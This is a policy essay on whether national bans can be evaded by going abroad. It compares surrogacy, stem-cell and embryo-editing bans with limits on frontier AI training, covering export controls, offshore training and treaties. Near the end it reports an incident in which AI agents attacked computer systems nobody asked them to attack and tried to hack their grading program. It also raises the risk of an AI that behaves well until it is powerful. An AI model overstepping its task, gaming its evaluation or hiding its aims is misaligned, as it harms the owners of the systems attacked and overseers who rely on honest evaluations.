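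### Punishing people for what they do abroad

Customary international law consists of rules that countries accept through long practice, without a treaty. It allows a country to forbid its citizens to do something anywhere in the world, but not to send its police abroad to arrest them. Italy's surrogacy law is consistent with that limit. Fortune's *Italy outlaws surrogacy for citizens abroad* (2024) reports that Italians who use surrogacy abroad can be prosecuted when they return home.

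Citizenship is the simplest basis for such a law, but Cohen describes others. A country can claim authority over an act that begins or ends on its territory and, more controversially, over an act abroad that harms one of its citizens. In each case the claim must be reasonable, which depends on factors such as how much the act affects the home country and how far the law would interfere with the host country's rules.

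Writing about John Zhang's case in 2016, Cohen said in *Initial Quick Thoughts on the Announcement of the Birth Through Mitochondrial Replacement* that without extraterritorial law there was "very little that a home country can do". It was not yet publicly known that Zhang had made the embryo in New York, where ordinary American law applied.

Cohen argues that countries should use extraterritorial law much more than they do. He imagines two Americans travelling to Murder Island, a country where murder is legal, and one killing the other. Almost everyone would want the United States to punish the killer, who enjoys American protection abroad and could have given up his citizenship first. The victim was also American and had the same claim to protection as at home. Cohen reasons that if a ban exists to protect citizens from serious harm, it should still apply when they travel abroad. It also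 seems unfair that only people who can afford to travel escape the law.

The argument works only if the ban at home is justified, which many travellers dispute. The bioethicist Guido Pennings, whom Cohen quotes, thinks letting people go abroad shows "the absolute minimum of respect for their moral autonomy". His view is more persuasive for a ban that divides the public than for one that nearly everybody supports.

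Even for someone who accepts the ban, the strength of Cohen's argument depends on its purpose:

- **Protecting a child.** The case is strong, because the child has not agreed to the risk. This would cover a ban on embryo editing that rests on the danger to the child.
- **Protecting a consenting adult.** The case is only as strong as the case for overruling adults for their own good. Many stem-cell patients fall into this group, unless the clinic has misled them.
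- **Protecting a woman in the host country from exploitation.** The home country has good reason to leave the matter to her own government, provided that she has agreed and that government represents her.
- **Condemning an act as wrong in itself.** The home country has the same reason to forbid it everywhere. Italy's government defends its law in these terms, saying that human life is not a commodity.

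Cohen allows exceptions. A country might hold back if the host country threatened serious retaliation, if the two countries' laws differed only slightly, or if travel were preventing the ban's repeal. Suppose 100 people a year die on Murder Island, but closing the loophole would lead influential people to repeal the ban at home, after which 1,000 would die. Anyone who mainly wants fewer deaths should then leave the loophole open. Something like this may have happened in New York, where adultery was the only ground for divorce until 1967. Cohen thinks the state was slow to reform because influential people could get a divorce in Mexico.

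Few countries have extended their limits on reproductive medicine to citizens abroad. Turkey did in 2010, when it threatened women who use donor sperm or eggs abroad with up to three years in prison. Enforcement is even rarer, partly because crimes abroad are hard to detect. West German customs officials once ordered gynaecological examinations of women suspected of having had abortions in the Netherlands. In one case, an official had spotted a nightgown and a clinic's brochure in a woman's car.

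Australia can detect overseas surrogacy, because parents have to apply for the child's citizenship and the national government counts these births every year. The likelier reason for the lack of prosecutions is that a conviction would also harm the child. The ALRC's *Surrogacy Discussion Paper Explainer* (2025) concluded that relying on criminal sanctions was ineffective.

Italy's law also faces a legal objection. Associazione Luca Coscioni's *Universal Crime of Surrogacy* (2024) argues that Italy may punish an act abroad only if it is also a crime where it took place. If courts accept that, the law will not apply in countries where surrogacy is legal, which are the ones it was written for. JURIST reports a minimum fine of €600,000, and such a heavy penalty may make judges more receptive to the objection.

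Extraterritorial law has had more success against the sexual abuse of children. Americans who travel abroad for sex with minors face up to 30 years in prison under a law that several US appeals courts have upheld. Prosecuting these offenders is far more appealing than prosecuting a parent who returns with a much-wanted baby, because few people sympathise with the offenders and convictions protect children.

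### Why there are so few treaties

A treaty could ban the work in every possible host country at once, if all of them joined. The closest example is the Oviedo Convention on human rights and medicine, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in April 1997. It allows changes to the human genome only for medical purposes, and never with the aim of changing the genome of a person's descendants. A January 1998 protocol added a ban on creating a human being genetically identical to another.

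The protocol succeeded because it left each country to define "human being", so a country that permitted research on cloned embryos could decide that an embryo was not one. The United Nations later failed because governments tried to settle that question in the treaty itself and could not.

About 30 countries have ratified the convention. Britain found it too strict and Germany found it too weak, so neither signed. The United States, Canada, Japan and Australia took part in drafting it but never joined, and neither did China. The convention therefore mostly binds European countries that were unlikely to allow cloning or embryo editing anyway.

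The convention also relies on its members to enforce it. Each must set penalties in its own law, and no international inspector checks compliance. Clinics have offered mitochondrial replacement in Greece and Albania, although both countries are parties. Lawyers disagree about whether the convention covers mitochondrial DNA, so this may not be a breach, but it shows how much room the general wording leaves each country.

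Annas and colleagues proposed a much stronger measure, a Convention on the Preservation of the Human Species that would have made cloning and inheritable genetic changes international crimes. The proposal grew out of a conference at Boston University in September 2001. Annas and colleagues thought the International Criminal Court should eventually try such cases, but they were willing to wait for that if countries first agreed on the crimes.

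They also saw the danger of tying the ban to research cloning, and an early draft left research cloning to an optional list of further measures. For countries that allowed it, they proposed practical barriers, such as banning the freezing of cloned embryos and forbidding fertility doctors to make or possess them. These rules would have let the research continue while making it harder to use a laboratory embryo to start a pregnancy. The proposal never became a treaty.

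The writer Gregory Stock, whose book they cite, predicted that no such treaty could be enforced because every country would have an economic incentive to defect and capture the market. In the 24 years since, this has not happened with embryo editing. No country in the 2020 survey of 106 explicitly permitted it, and Preventive was still looking for a host country in 2025. But there has been no working product to sell. Where a market existed, as in surrogacy and stem-cell treatment, several countries took the business. A treaty is probably easiest to agree on before anyone earns money from the practice, but that is also when it seems least urgent.

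### Whether countries decided separately

The formula for the most permissive country assumes that governments decide independently, but they often responded to the same events. The news of Dolly the sheep, cloned in Scotland, prompted governments all over the world to consider human cloning. The cloning protocol came less than a year later, Israel passed a law against cloning and inheritable changes in 1998, and more than 30 countries had banned all human cloning by 2005.

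Copying of this kind makes it less likely that at least one country will permit the work. In the earlier example, 190 countries each had a 2% chance of permitting it, so the chance that at least one would was about 98%. If those countries form 20 blocs that each decide as one, with the same 2% chance per bloc, it falls to about 33% (1 − 0.98^20).

India, Thailand, Nepal and Cambodia all closed surrogacy to foreigners within about two years. The later bans may partly have copied the earlier ones, but each ban also pushed agencies into the next country, where they helped cause the problems that led to its ban. Because the bans came one after another, the agencies usually had somewhere to go.

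Bans can also make other countries more willing to keep allowing a practice. When the Asian host countries closed, Georgia and Ukraine gained customers and so had more to lose by closing too. Governments seem to copy each other's bans most readily when nobody at home profits from the practice, as with cloning. If a practice already has paying customers, the formula may understate the chance that some country keeps allowing it.

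## Could a frontier AI developer move its training abroad?

Frontier AI already has paying customers, and several countries compete to host its data centres, so a developer that could not train a model at home might easily find a government willing to host the training. Getting chips there would be much harder. Chinese companies have trained models in other countries while keeping their headquarters in China. No leading American developer has left the United States, and the US government could probably stop one that tried.

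### What a developer would have to move

Governments can block a move with *export controls*, which require official permission to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. They can also use banking law, visas and planning rules.

| What a developer needs | How easily it moves | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slowly and visibly | Mainly the US, through export controls |
| Power and data centres | Not at all; the developer must build or rent new ones | The host country and its local authorities |
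| Staff | Easily, if they want to go | The host country, through visas |
| Model weights | In hours, over the internet | The home country, if it has a rule and notices |
| Money | Quickly, until a bank refuses | Mainly the US, through sanctions and banks |
| Customers | They stay put, but a company can serve them from abroad | Any government whose citizens are customers |

Most AI chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 went there, compared with about 10% to China. The American share of new compute was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. A developer that rents chips from one of these companies can't take the chips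 with it if it moves abroad.

A company might abandon its old chips if it could buy new ones. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, a company's current chips would provide only about 9% of the capacity it would need in two years to keep its share of the total. But one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) reports that production can't keep up with demand. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A company that the US government had cut off would therefore struggle to replace the chips it left behind.

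Access to electricity is one reason to train abroad. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* found that a data centre's returns depend more on how soon it can get power than on energy prices or tax breaks. The United States is among the fastest countries at providing that power, but some of its counties have stopped new construction, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Training can also be done almost anywhere with enough power, whereas a data centre that answers users' questions works better near the users.

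Model weights are the easiest part of a developer's operation to move abroad. A US rule issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed the control on weights in November 2026. With the weights, a company could run and refine its current model abroad, but it would still need the chips to train a much larger successor.

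Staff can take what they know to a foreign employer, but a few engineers can't remember a whole company's code and data. A developer also needs customers to pay for its next training run. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, so a developer that lost access to the American market might have trouble paying for its next model even if it kept its chips.

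### Why American companies probably can't leave

Redwood Research considers a company that wants to escape US authority completely, perhaps because of strict regulation or a president who abuses power. It argues that the president could use existing powers to stop the company without asking Congress.

Chip export rules are the most direct obstacle to moving training abroad. A company that ships its own chips to its own building in another country is exporting them. The president can change the list of controlled items at will. The government can also threaten to cut off chip manufacturers from American equipment and software if they supply a company that has left the country.

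The International Emergency Economic Powers Act goes further by letting the president freeze assets and block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest, in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. A departing company could hardly avoid such transactions even if it left all its chips behind, because it would need foreign landlords, banks and suppliers. A court has ruled against President Trump's use of the act to impose tariffs, but Redwood Research thinks that ruling would not protect a departing company, because a ban on a transaction, unlike a tariff, is not a tax.

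The company would also depend on businesses that must obey American law. Nearly every major international bank wants to operate in the United States and would refuse a customer under sanctions, which would make it hard even to pay salaries. American cloud companies would have to cut it off too.

Leaving secretly would be close to impossible. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, while a frontier developer would need to move millions. At 3,000 chips a shipment, one million chips would take more than 300 shipments. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had nonetheless brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. But they had years to do it, and nobody was watching a well-known company's data centre for those chips to disappear.

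A president would have to be willing to use these powers. Redwood Research compares the departure of a frontier AI company to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. It expects an uproar and quick action, since both parties regard America's lead in AI as a matter of national security. It also points out that stopping a company from leaving is legally much easier than nationalising it.

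This argument is convincing if the company leaves suddenly and completely and the president opposes the move. It is weaker if the president is indifferent or the company moves gradually.

### How the argument could fail

The US government has let many advanced chips go abroad, even to China, its main rival. A January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) allowed exporters to apply for licences to sell chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 to China. It limited shipments of each product to half of what American customers received and required buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could permit sales of up to one million chips.

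A government this relaxed about chip sales might also be relaxed about an AI company leaving. Redwood Research replies that American firms profit from chip sales and that the government can stop the sales later, while a company that has left is hard to bring back. The administration did tighten its chip rules in November 2026, within a year of loosening them, which partly supports this reply. But it acted days after a scandal over alleged Chinese spying led Nvidia's chief executive to resign. Chip policy has changed too quickly to be a good guide to what a president would do about a departing company.

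Expanding abroad gradually might never provoke the uproar that Redwood Research expects. If a developer with all its chips in the United States multiplied its compute by 3.3 each year and put half of its new chips abroad, about 35% of its compute would be abroad after one year and 45% after two, without moving any installed chips. Redwood Research expects a backlash even against a slow exit, which seems right as long as the company wants to keep its American banks, investors and cloud contracts.

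A company could instead move its headquarters to Europe and keep renting data centres in the United States. This would be easier, but the US government could still order the data centres to stop serving the company.

The most serious weakness is that the president doesn't have to use any of these powers. Redwood Research mentions that Anthropic faced threats of losing all its defence contracts after a dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. A president in a dispute like that might be glad to see the company leave, though one who thought its technology dangerous or valuable would more likely try to keep control of it. It is easier to imagine a president who is indifferent to companies leaving. If Congress passed limits on training over the president's objections, the president could approve the licences that let companies train elsewhere, and export controls would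 then do little to enforce the limits.

### Chinese companies that train abroad

The Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres by November 2025, according to The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025). The practice had grown steadily since April 2025, when the US government restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made for China.

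The companies typically leased data centres that non-Chinese firms owned and ran. A data-centre operator in Singapore called this "an obvious choice" and said it was all legal. w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* describes one such plan, in which a partner, Aolani, would buy the chips. Aolani's spokesperson said it was then operating only about $100 million worth of hardware, so most of the project had yet to be built.

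In these cases the companies moved only their computation abroad. Their engineers could stay in China, use the rented chips over the internet and bring the finished weights home as a file. The owners, most of the staff and much of the business remained under Chinese law.

The companies were also avoiding an American limit on chips, not a Chinese ban on training. If China banned large training runs, renting chips in Malaysia would not protect Alibaba, because the Chinese government could punish the company's managers at home. The same would be true of an American company that rented chips abroad to avoid an American ban, if the ban covered what the company did in other countries. Offshore training is therefore good evidence that computation can cross borders easily, but we can learn little from it about whether a developer can escape its own government.

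Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country, so they have to adapt models to local clients' data in China. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, trained at home because it had collected a large stock of Nvidia chips before the American bans. It was also working with Huawei on Chinese chips.

### Washington follows the chips abroad

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed much of this route in two steps. In May 2026 it confirmed that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies need a licence for advanced chips wherever they are located, according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Companies could still rent chips that somebody else owned. In November the bureau issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting around the restrictions "through remote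 computing arrangements" (BIS, 2026).

The rule took effect on November 19, 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip power. About 760 H100 chips would reach that threshold, and ByteDance's planned 36,000 newer chips in Malaysia would exceed it roughly a hundredfold. The rule counts linked sites together, so a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its work across them.

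Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster considers the rule's claims about the legality of earlier rentals open to challenge.

Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reported that companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from this requirement if monthly reports are filed. An American developer can therefore expand in Malaysia without a licence, but it would lose the exemption if it moved its headquarters there.

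Chinese companies anticipated the rule and were hurrying to rent Nvidia chips abroad a week before it came out, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). After its release, Alibaba warned that the rule could affect some of the company's data-centre plans (Chan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*). By early December, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to Chinese chips and services, according to Reuters' *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026).

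Banks reacted before the rule appeared. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, quoted bankers who said about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, later counted four delayed loans worth $7.8 billion but found no reported cancellations. This supports Redwood Research's point about banks, since lenders held back before anyone had punished them.

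Malaysia had strong reasons to resist the American chip rules. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *Sudden chill amid a boom*, 2026). Yet its government said that data centres must comply with the rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). It was also considering a law to monitor how they use advanced chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). A host country whose whole data-centre industry needs American chips can't easily defy the United States for one customer.

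The rule is only weeks old, so nobody can yet say how well it works. Smuggling could replace some of the lost rentals. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, and Epoch AI thinks smuggled chips could explain the difference. Chinese chips are the legal alternative, but they are scarce. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

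### American data centres in the Gulf

In May 2025 President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Both countries offer cheap energy, quick permits and state money, and their investment funds have also invested in AI infrastructure elsewhere. American developers who build there are expanding with the president's approval and remain American companies, so they are not escaping American rules.

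Training abroad could still weaken American control later. Brookings warns that host countries could gain leverage over the United States if much of the American AI industry depended on them, and that a company could not quickly rebuild a large training centre elsewhere. The host government would also have legal authority over the centre and could demand data or changes in how the company runs it.

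The US government can refuse to allow further chip exports. The November rule restored licence requirements for groups of countries that include both Gulf states, so a government that seized a data centre would probably never get another shipment. If the world's computing capacity keeps growing as fast as it has, the seized chips would soon be a small part of the total. This prospect would strongly deter a host government from seizing a data centre during a slow dispute, but would deter it less if it thought a single training run would be decisive.

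War is another risk. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. The strikes cut power, and the fire-suppression systems caused water damage. A company that needs a safe site for months of training might reasonably prefer Texas, even if the permit takes longer.

### Beijing's hold on Chinese developers

Moving its headquarters may not free a developer from Chinese control either. Manus, an AI agent company, began in China and moved its base to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exporting technology and investing abroad. The ministry was treating the company's technology as Chinese because its founders had developed it in China. Manus builds on other companies' models and didn't have many chips to move, so it was much easier to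 relocate than a frontier developer would be.

In October 2026 the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models abroad but not access to them through websites and apps, and it exempts technology that is already public. A Chinese company that wanted to put a restricted model in a Malaysian data centre could then need permission from Beijing as well as an American licence for the chips. The ministry said most AI technology would remain free to export, so the effect of the controls depends largely on which models it restricts.

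### Threats to leave over regulation

AI companies have threatened to leave places whose rules they disliked, but the best-known threats were not to move training abroad. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the European Union's planned AI Act and would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI later opened offices in the EU, including one in Dublin.

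Altman was threatening to withdraw a product from customers. This can pressure a government whose citizens want the product, but OpenAI would have lost sales by withdrawing it and would not have been freed to do anything new, since it was already training its models in the United States.

In August 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. It warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that it would cover any company doing business in California, wherever its headquarters were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so nobody learned whether companies would have left. A year later he signed a milder law on AI safety, and OpenAI kept its headquarters in San Francisco.

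Both episodes suggest that it's easy to threaten to leave without meaning it, though two cases can't show that every such threat is empty. If Redwood Research is right, an American company's threat to leave the country should carry even less weight, because the government could stop the company from leaving. Legislators might still give in if they don't know that.

### If training becomes cheaper

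Chips give governments this much control only because frontier training needs so many of them. Some models already do well with far fewer. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matched Grok 4, a model nearly 90 times larger, on several benchmarks because its developers selected training data more carefully.

Suppose a dangerous ability takes 100,000 chips to train today and better methods cut that number by two-thirds each year. Training it would take about 11,000 chips after two years and 1,200 after four. In the fifth year, the number would fall below the roughly 760 chips at which the November rule starts to apply. A small company could then rent enough chips in almost any country, and smugglers could deliver them in one batch.

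The newest frontier models would not become easier to move in the same way, because leading developers use better methods to build stronger models, not just to save money. Chip controls could therefore block a developer's frontier training abroad for much longer than they could block it from reproducing an older model there. Someone who worries about a fixed level of danger would care about how long the controls can block the older model.

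Developers appear to be spending a growing share of their compute on running models and on research, although Brookings notes that experts disagree about the trend. If developers moved away from very large training runs, they would still need many chips, but could divide the work among smaller data centres in several countries. No single data centre would be essential, and regulators would have to add up a company's compute across borders to know how much it was using.

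## Where the biomedical comparison holds for AI and where it fails

People who want to slow AI often cite human cloning as a precedent, because the world seems to have simply decided against it. Matthew Barnett and Greg Colbourn debated this online in 2023 among effective altruists, many of whom fear that AI could cause human extinction. Barnett thought an indefinite pause on advanced AI would probably require a world government, because any country that ignored the pause could become enormously rich. He compared such a country to a tax haven. Most governments dislike tax havens, but the havens survive because they profit from being havens.

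Colbourn replied that a taboo would be enough if people believed advanced AI would probably kill everyone, and he asked how many human clones had ever been born.

Barnett thought a long taboo on AI was possible but unlikely. Several well-funded companies were already trying to build AI that could do nearly all intellectual work, and as far as he knew, no comparable organization had ever tried to clone people. He guessed that cloning one person might cost tens of millions of dollars, while such an AI might eventually cost about $1 million to train and could then be copied. Colbourn answered that eugenics had been respectable until the Nazis, and that governments would at first need to ban only large concentrations of chips.

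Barnett is right about the companies, but the cost estimate is probably too high. If cloning a person succeeded as often as cloning the gene-edited monkeys did, one clone would take about 13 surrogates, costing $1.6 million to $2 million at American prices. A rich person could have afforded that any time since 2013, so Greely's puzzle is still some evidence of a taboo, though only against something few people want.

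### Whether societies often turn down profitable technologies

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argues from examples beyond cloning that economic pressure to develop a technology is weaker than people think. Katja Grace, an AI researcher, lists valuable technologies that people have held back out of concern for safety or ethics, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. The FDA, for example, banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year. Countries have barely pursued human genetic modification, even without an explicit agreement to avoid it.

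Grace also lists objections, including one from the writer Scott Alexander that a campaign to slow AI would mostly slow the United States and its most careful companies, leaving AI development to reckless ones. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, commented on Grace's essay that its examples of slowing AI were too different from one another, and that some were not really about slowing AI.

Another problem is that many of the technologies on the list were held back only in some countries. France banned fracking, while the United States used it to become the world's largest oil producer. European farmers grow few genetically modified crops, but farmers in North and South America grow them on a vast scale. These examples show that a country can give up a profitable technology, but in both cases other countries kept using it. Human cloning and heritable editing are better examples of worldwide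 restraint, but neither has had a reliable product to sell.

Grace looked for examples of restraint, which makes restraint seem common, just as looking for examples of medical travel makes evading bans seem common. But people also tend to forget technologies that nobody developed, which makes restraint seem rarer.

### Comparing AI with the biomedical cases

The table compares seven features that affect whether one country's limit on frontier AI would work. The last column gives each feature's effect relative to a typical biomedical ban.

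| Feature | Biomedical cases | Frontier AI | Effect on a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money at stake | About $4 billion a year in surrogacy, much less in embryo editing | Potentially trillions of dollars | Much harder to keep |
| Capable actors | Thousands of clinics and scientists | A handful of companies in a few countries | Much easier to enforce |
| Facilities | Rented rooms or an IVF laboratory | Huge data centres full of scarce chips | Much easier to enforce, unless training becomes cheap |
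| Patients | Needed for everything except pathogen research | None | Slightly harder to enforce |
| Product | Usually a treatment or a child | A file | Much harder to contain after training |
| Governments | Mostly hostile or indifferent | Often sponsors | Much harder to adopt, but easier to keep companies at home |
| Harm | Mostly to patients, children and surrogates | Possibly worldwide | Somewhat easier to agree on, but failure costs more |

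Far more money is at stake in AI than in the biomedical cases. Anthropic has claimed a potential market of $30 trillion, according to Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. A company preparing to sell shares has a strong incentive to give a high figure, but even 1% of this one would be 75 times the world surrogacy market in 2015.

Few companies can build frontier AI, so they are easy to watch, but a limit has to cover all of them because stopping only one would achieve little. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that leading American AI companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

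A training run needs no patients, so a regulator can't notice it through a hospital, consent form or medical licence. This matters only slightly, because those checks failed to stop He Jiankui and a large data centre is much easier to notice than a fertility patient. The lack of patients matters more for sales. A Korean with back pain has to travel to a clinic in Japan, or at least send cells there, but someone in Korea can use a model hosted in any country over the internet.

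Once an AI model has been trained, its largest difference from a medical procedure is that it can be copied. A stem-cell clinic in Panama treats one patient at a time, and closing it ends the treatments. A developer in a permissive country could supply a model to the whole world, and closing the developer would not remove copies already downloaded or stolen. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to secure the weights. The closest biomedical parallel to such copying is a pathogen that escapes from a laboratory and spreads by itself.

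Several governments want to lead the world in AI, whereas none wanted to lead in cloning babies. That ambition makes them reluctant to limit AI and reluctant to let a leading company leave. Government support therefore makes companies less likely to move abroad to avoid restrictions, and makes it more likely that developers already in other countries will do the restricted work instead.

Harm that crosses borders gives other countries a reason to put pressure on the host country. When a clinic in Mexico injures an American, the governments of Germany and India have no reason to get involved, but they would if a model trained in Mexico could attack their power grids. This is probably only a modest advantage for regulating AI, because dangerous pathogen research could also cause global harm and there is still no worldwide ban on it.

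Most of the features that help a government enforce a limit on AI apply to training. Once a model is trained, it can be copied, which makes enforcement much harder. A limit on AI therefore has to work before a dangerous model exists, whereas a medical regulator that acts late can still protect future patients.

### Whether governments could wait for a scandal

Several host countries acted only after something went wrong. Germany's XCell-Center closed about eight months after a child died. Thailand passed its surrogacy law within about a year of the Gammy scandal. China made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime 25 months after the news of He Jiankui's experiment. In each case, only a few people had been harmed, and the government still had time to protect nearly everyone else.

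With AI, it might be too dangerous for governments to wait for several incidents before acting. Suppose one serious AI incident in ten would be catastrophic, incidents are independent, and governments act only after the third. The chance that at least one of the first three is catastrophic is then 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The chance that a single incident in stem-cell treatment or surrogacy would devastate a country is practically zero.

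The usual reply is that smaller incidents will come first, and one has already happened. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a large group of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the incident helped persuade Amodei to call, in September 2026, for slower development.

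Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over a large share of the computers on the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A government as quick as Germany's was with the XCell-Center might act in time, but one as slow as China's was after He Jiankui would be more than a year late. If AI progresses more slowly than Amodei feared, governments have longer.

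A small incident also has to alarm people. The surrogacy and embryo-editing scandals involved babies, whom the public could easily sympathise with. An attack on servers is less moving, although this one changed at least one chief executive's mind.

There may be no useful warning if a dangerous AI behaves well until it is powerful. Barnett raised this as an obstacle to a taboo, since people would not fear a system that seemed harmless. Colbourn agreed that it was a "massive problem" and compared it to asking for a global lockdown in December 2019, before people had seen COVID-19 deaths. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful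 systems. The possible lack of warning is a good reason not to rely on a scandal, although small incidents are still valuable.

### If American companies stop and Chinese companies continue

Export controls might keep every American developer at home, but developers already in China could continue their work. An extraterritorial American law would not stop them from taking the place of American developers.

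The effect of an American pause depends on how far behind the Chinese developers are. Suppose American companies stop for *L* months while the best Chinese developer, which is *g* months behind, continues at its usual speed. If the pause lasts longer than *g* months, that developer catches up and takes the lead. The pause therefore delays the most advanced AI in the world by *L* or *g* months, whichever is shorter. If the gap is six months, a three-month pause delays it by three months, while a two-year pause delays it by only six months and gives China the lead.

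This probably understates the delay, because Chinese developers learn from American models and have far fewer chips. If they slowed to half speed without American models to learn from, they would need a year to close a six-month gap. Grace warns against dismissing a delay because it is temporary, and even six months could help if researchers spent them making models safer. But a long pause by the United States alone would mostly change who builds the most advanced AI.

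Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold offer a way to think about how companies and governments respond to each other. In *AI regulation* (2025), they treat regulation as a game with several moves:

1. A government decides whether to regulate.
2. If it does, companies comply with the rules or evade them.
3. If they evade the rules, the government tolerates this or enforces them more strictly, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad.
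4. Companies can then give up and leave that country's market.

A country can therefore end up with no rules, rules that companies follow, rules that some companies evade, or rules that lead some companies to keep their products out. When many countries make these choices at once, they may keep different local rules, agree on common ones, follow the strictest large market, or end up with separate AI industries. Lancieri and colleagues expect governments to act independently on matters such as computing and training data, and to cooperate selectively where that brings economic benefits. They think common rules are most likely within small groups of countries with similar interests.

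The model fits the stem-cell trade quite well. Clinics evaded the rules, the FDA took some of them to court, and some sellers moved their procedures abroad. The model fits a limit on dangerous AI training less well. Lancieri and colleagues note that when a company leaves a market, the country loses the company's products but protects its own citizens. That is true of a chatbot that breaks privacy law, but an AI model that could help someone start an epidemic could harm people even in countries where its developer sells nothing.

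Lancieri and colleagues' model also helps show that the United States could be the host country. In January 2025 President Trump signed an order rescinding several of the previous administration's AI safety measures. The researchers thought companies might take this as an invitation to move operations to the United States. A European government with strict rules might therefore worry more about companies moving to California than to a small permissive state.

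### The most permissive of a few capable countries

In the formula for the most permissive country, *P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, *n* is now the number of countries able to host frontier training, and *p* is the chance that a given one of them allows training beyond a limit. The table assumes that *p* is the same for every country. Its last row also assumes a 50% chance that all five countries copy one leader and a 50% chance that they decide independently.

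| Capable countries | *p* = 2% | *p* = 20% | *p* = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, deciding independently | 4% | 36% | 75% |
| Five, deciding independently | 10% | 67% | 97% |
| Five, copying one leader half the time | 6% | 44% | 73% |

If almost every government dislikes a practice, the chance that any given country permits it might be 2%. At that rate, a permissive country is much less likely to exist if only five countries are capable of the practice than if 190 are. But governments that sponsor AI are much more likely to permit it. If each has a 50% chance of doing so, five countries are almost as likely to include a permissive one as 190 countries with a 2% chance each. Having few capable countries therefore helps only if those countries can also be persuaded not to permit it.

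Copying lowers *P*, but governments may copy permission as well as restraint. If one country refused a limit and the other four then abandoned it, *P* would stay the same, since at least one country was going to refuse anyway. The result would still be worse, because five countries would be racing instead of one.

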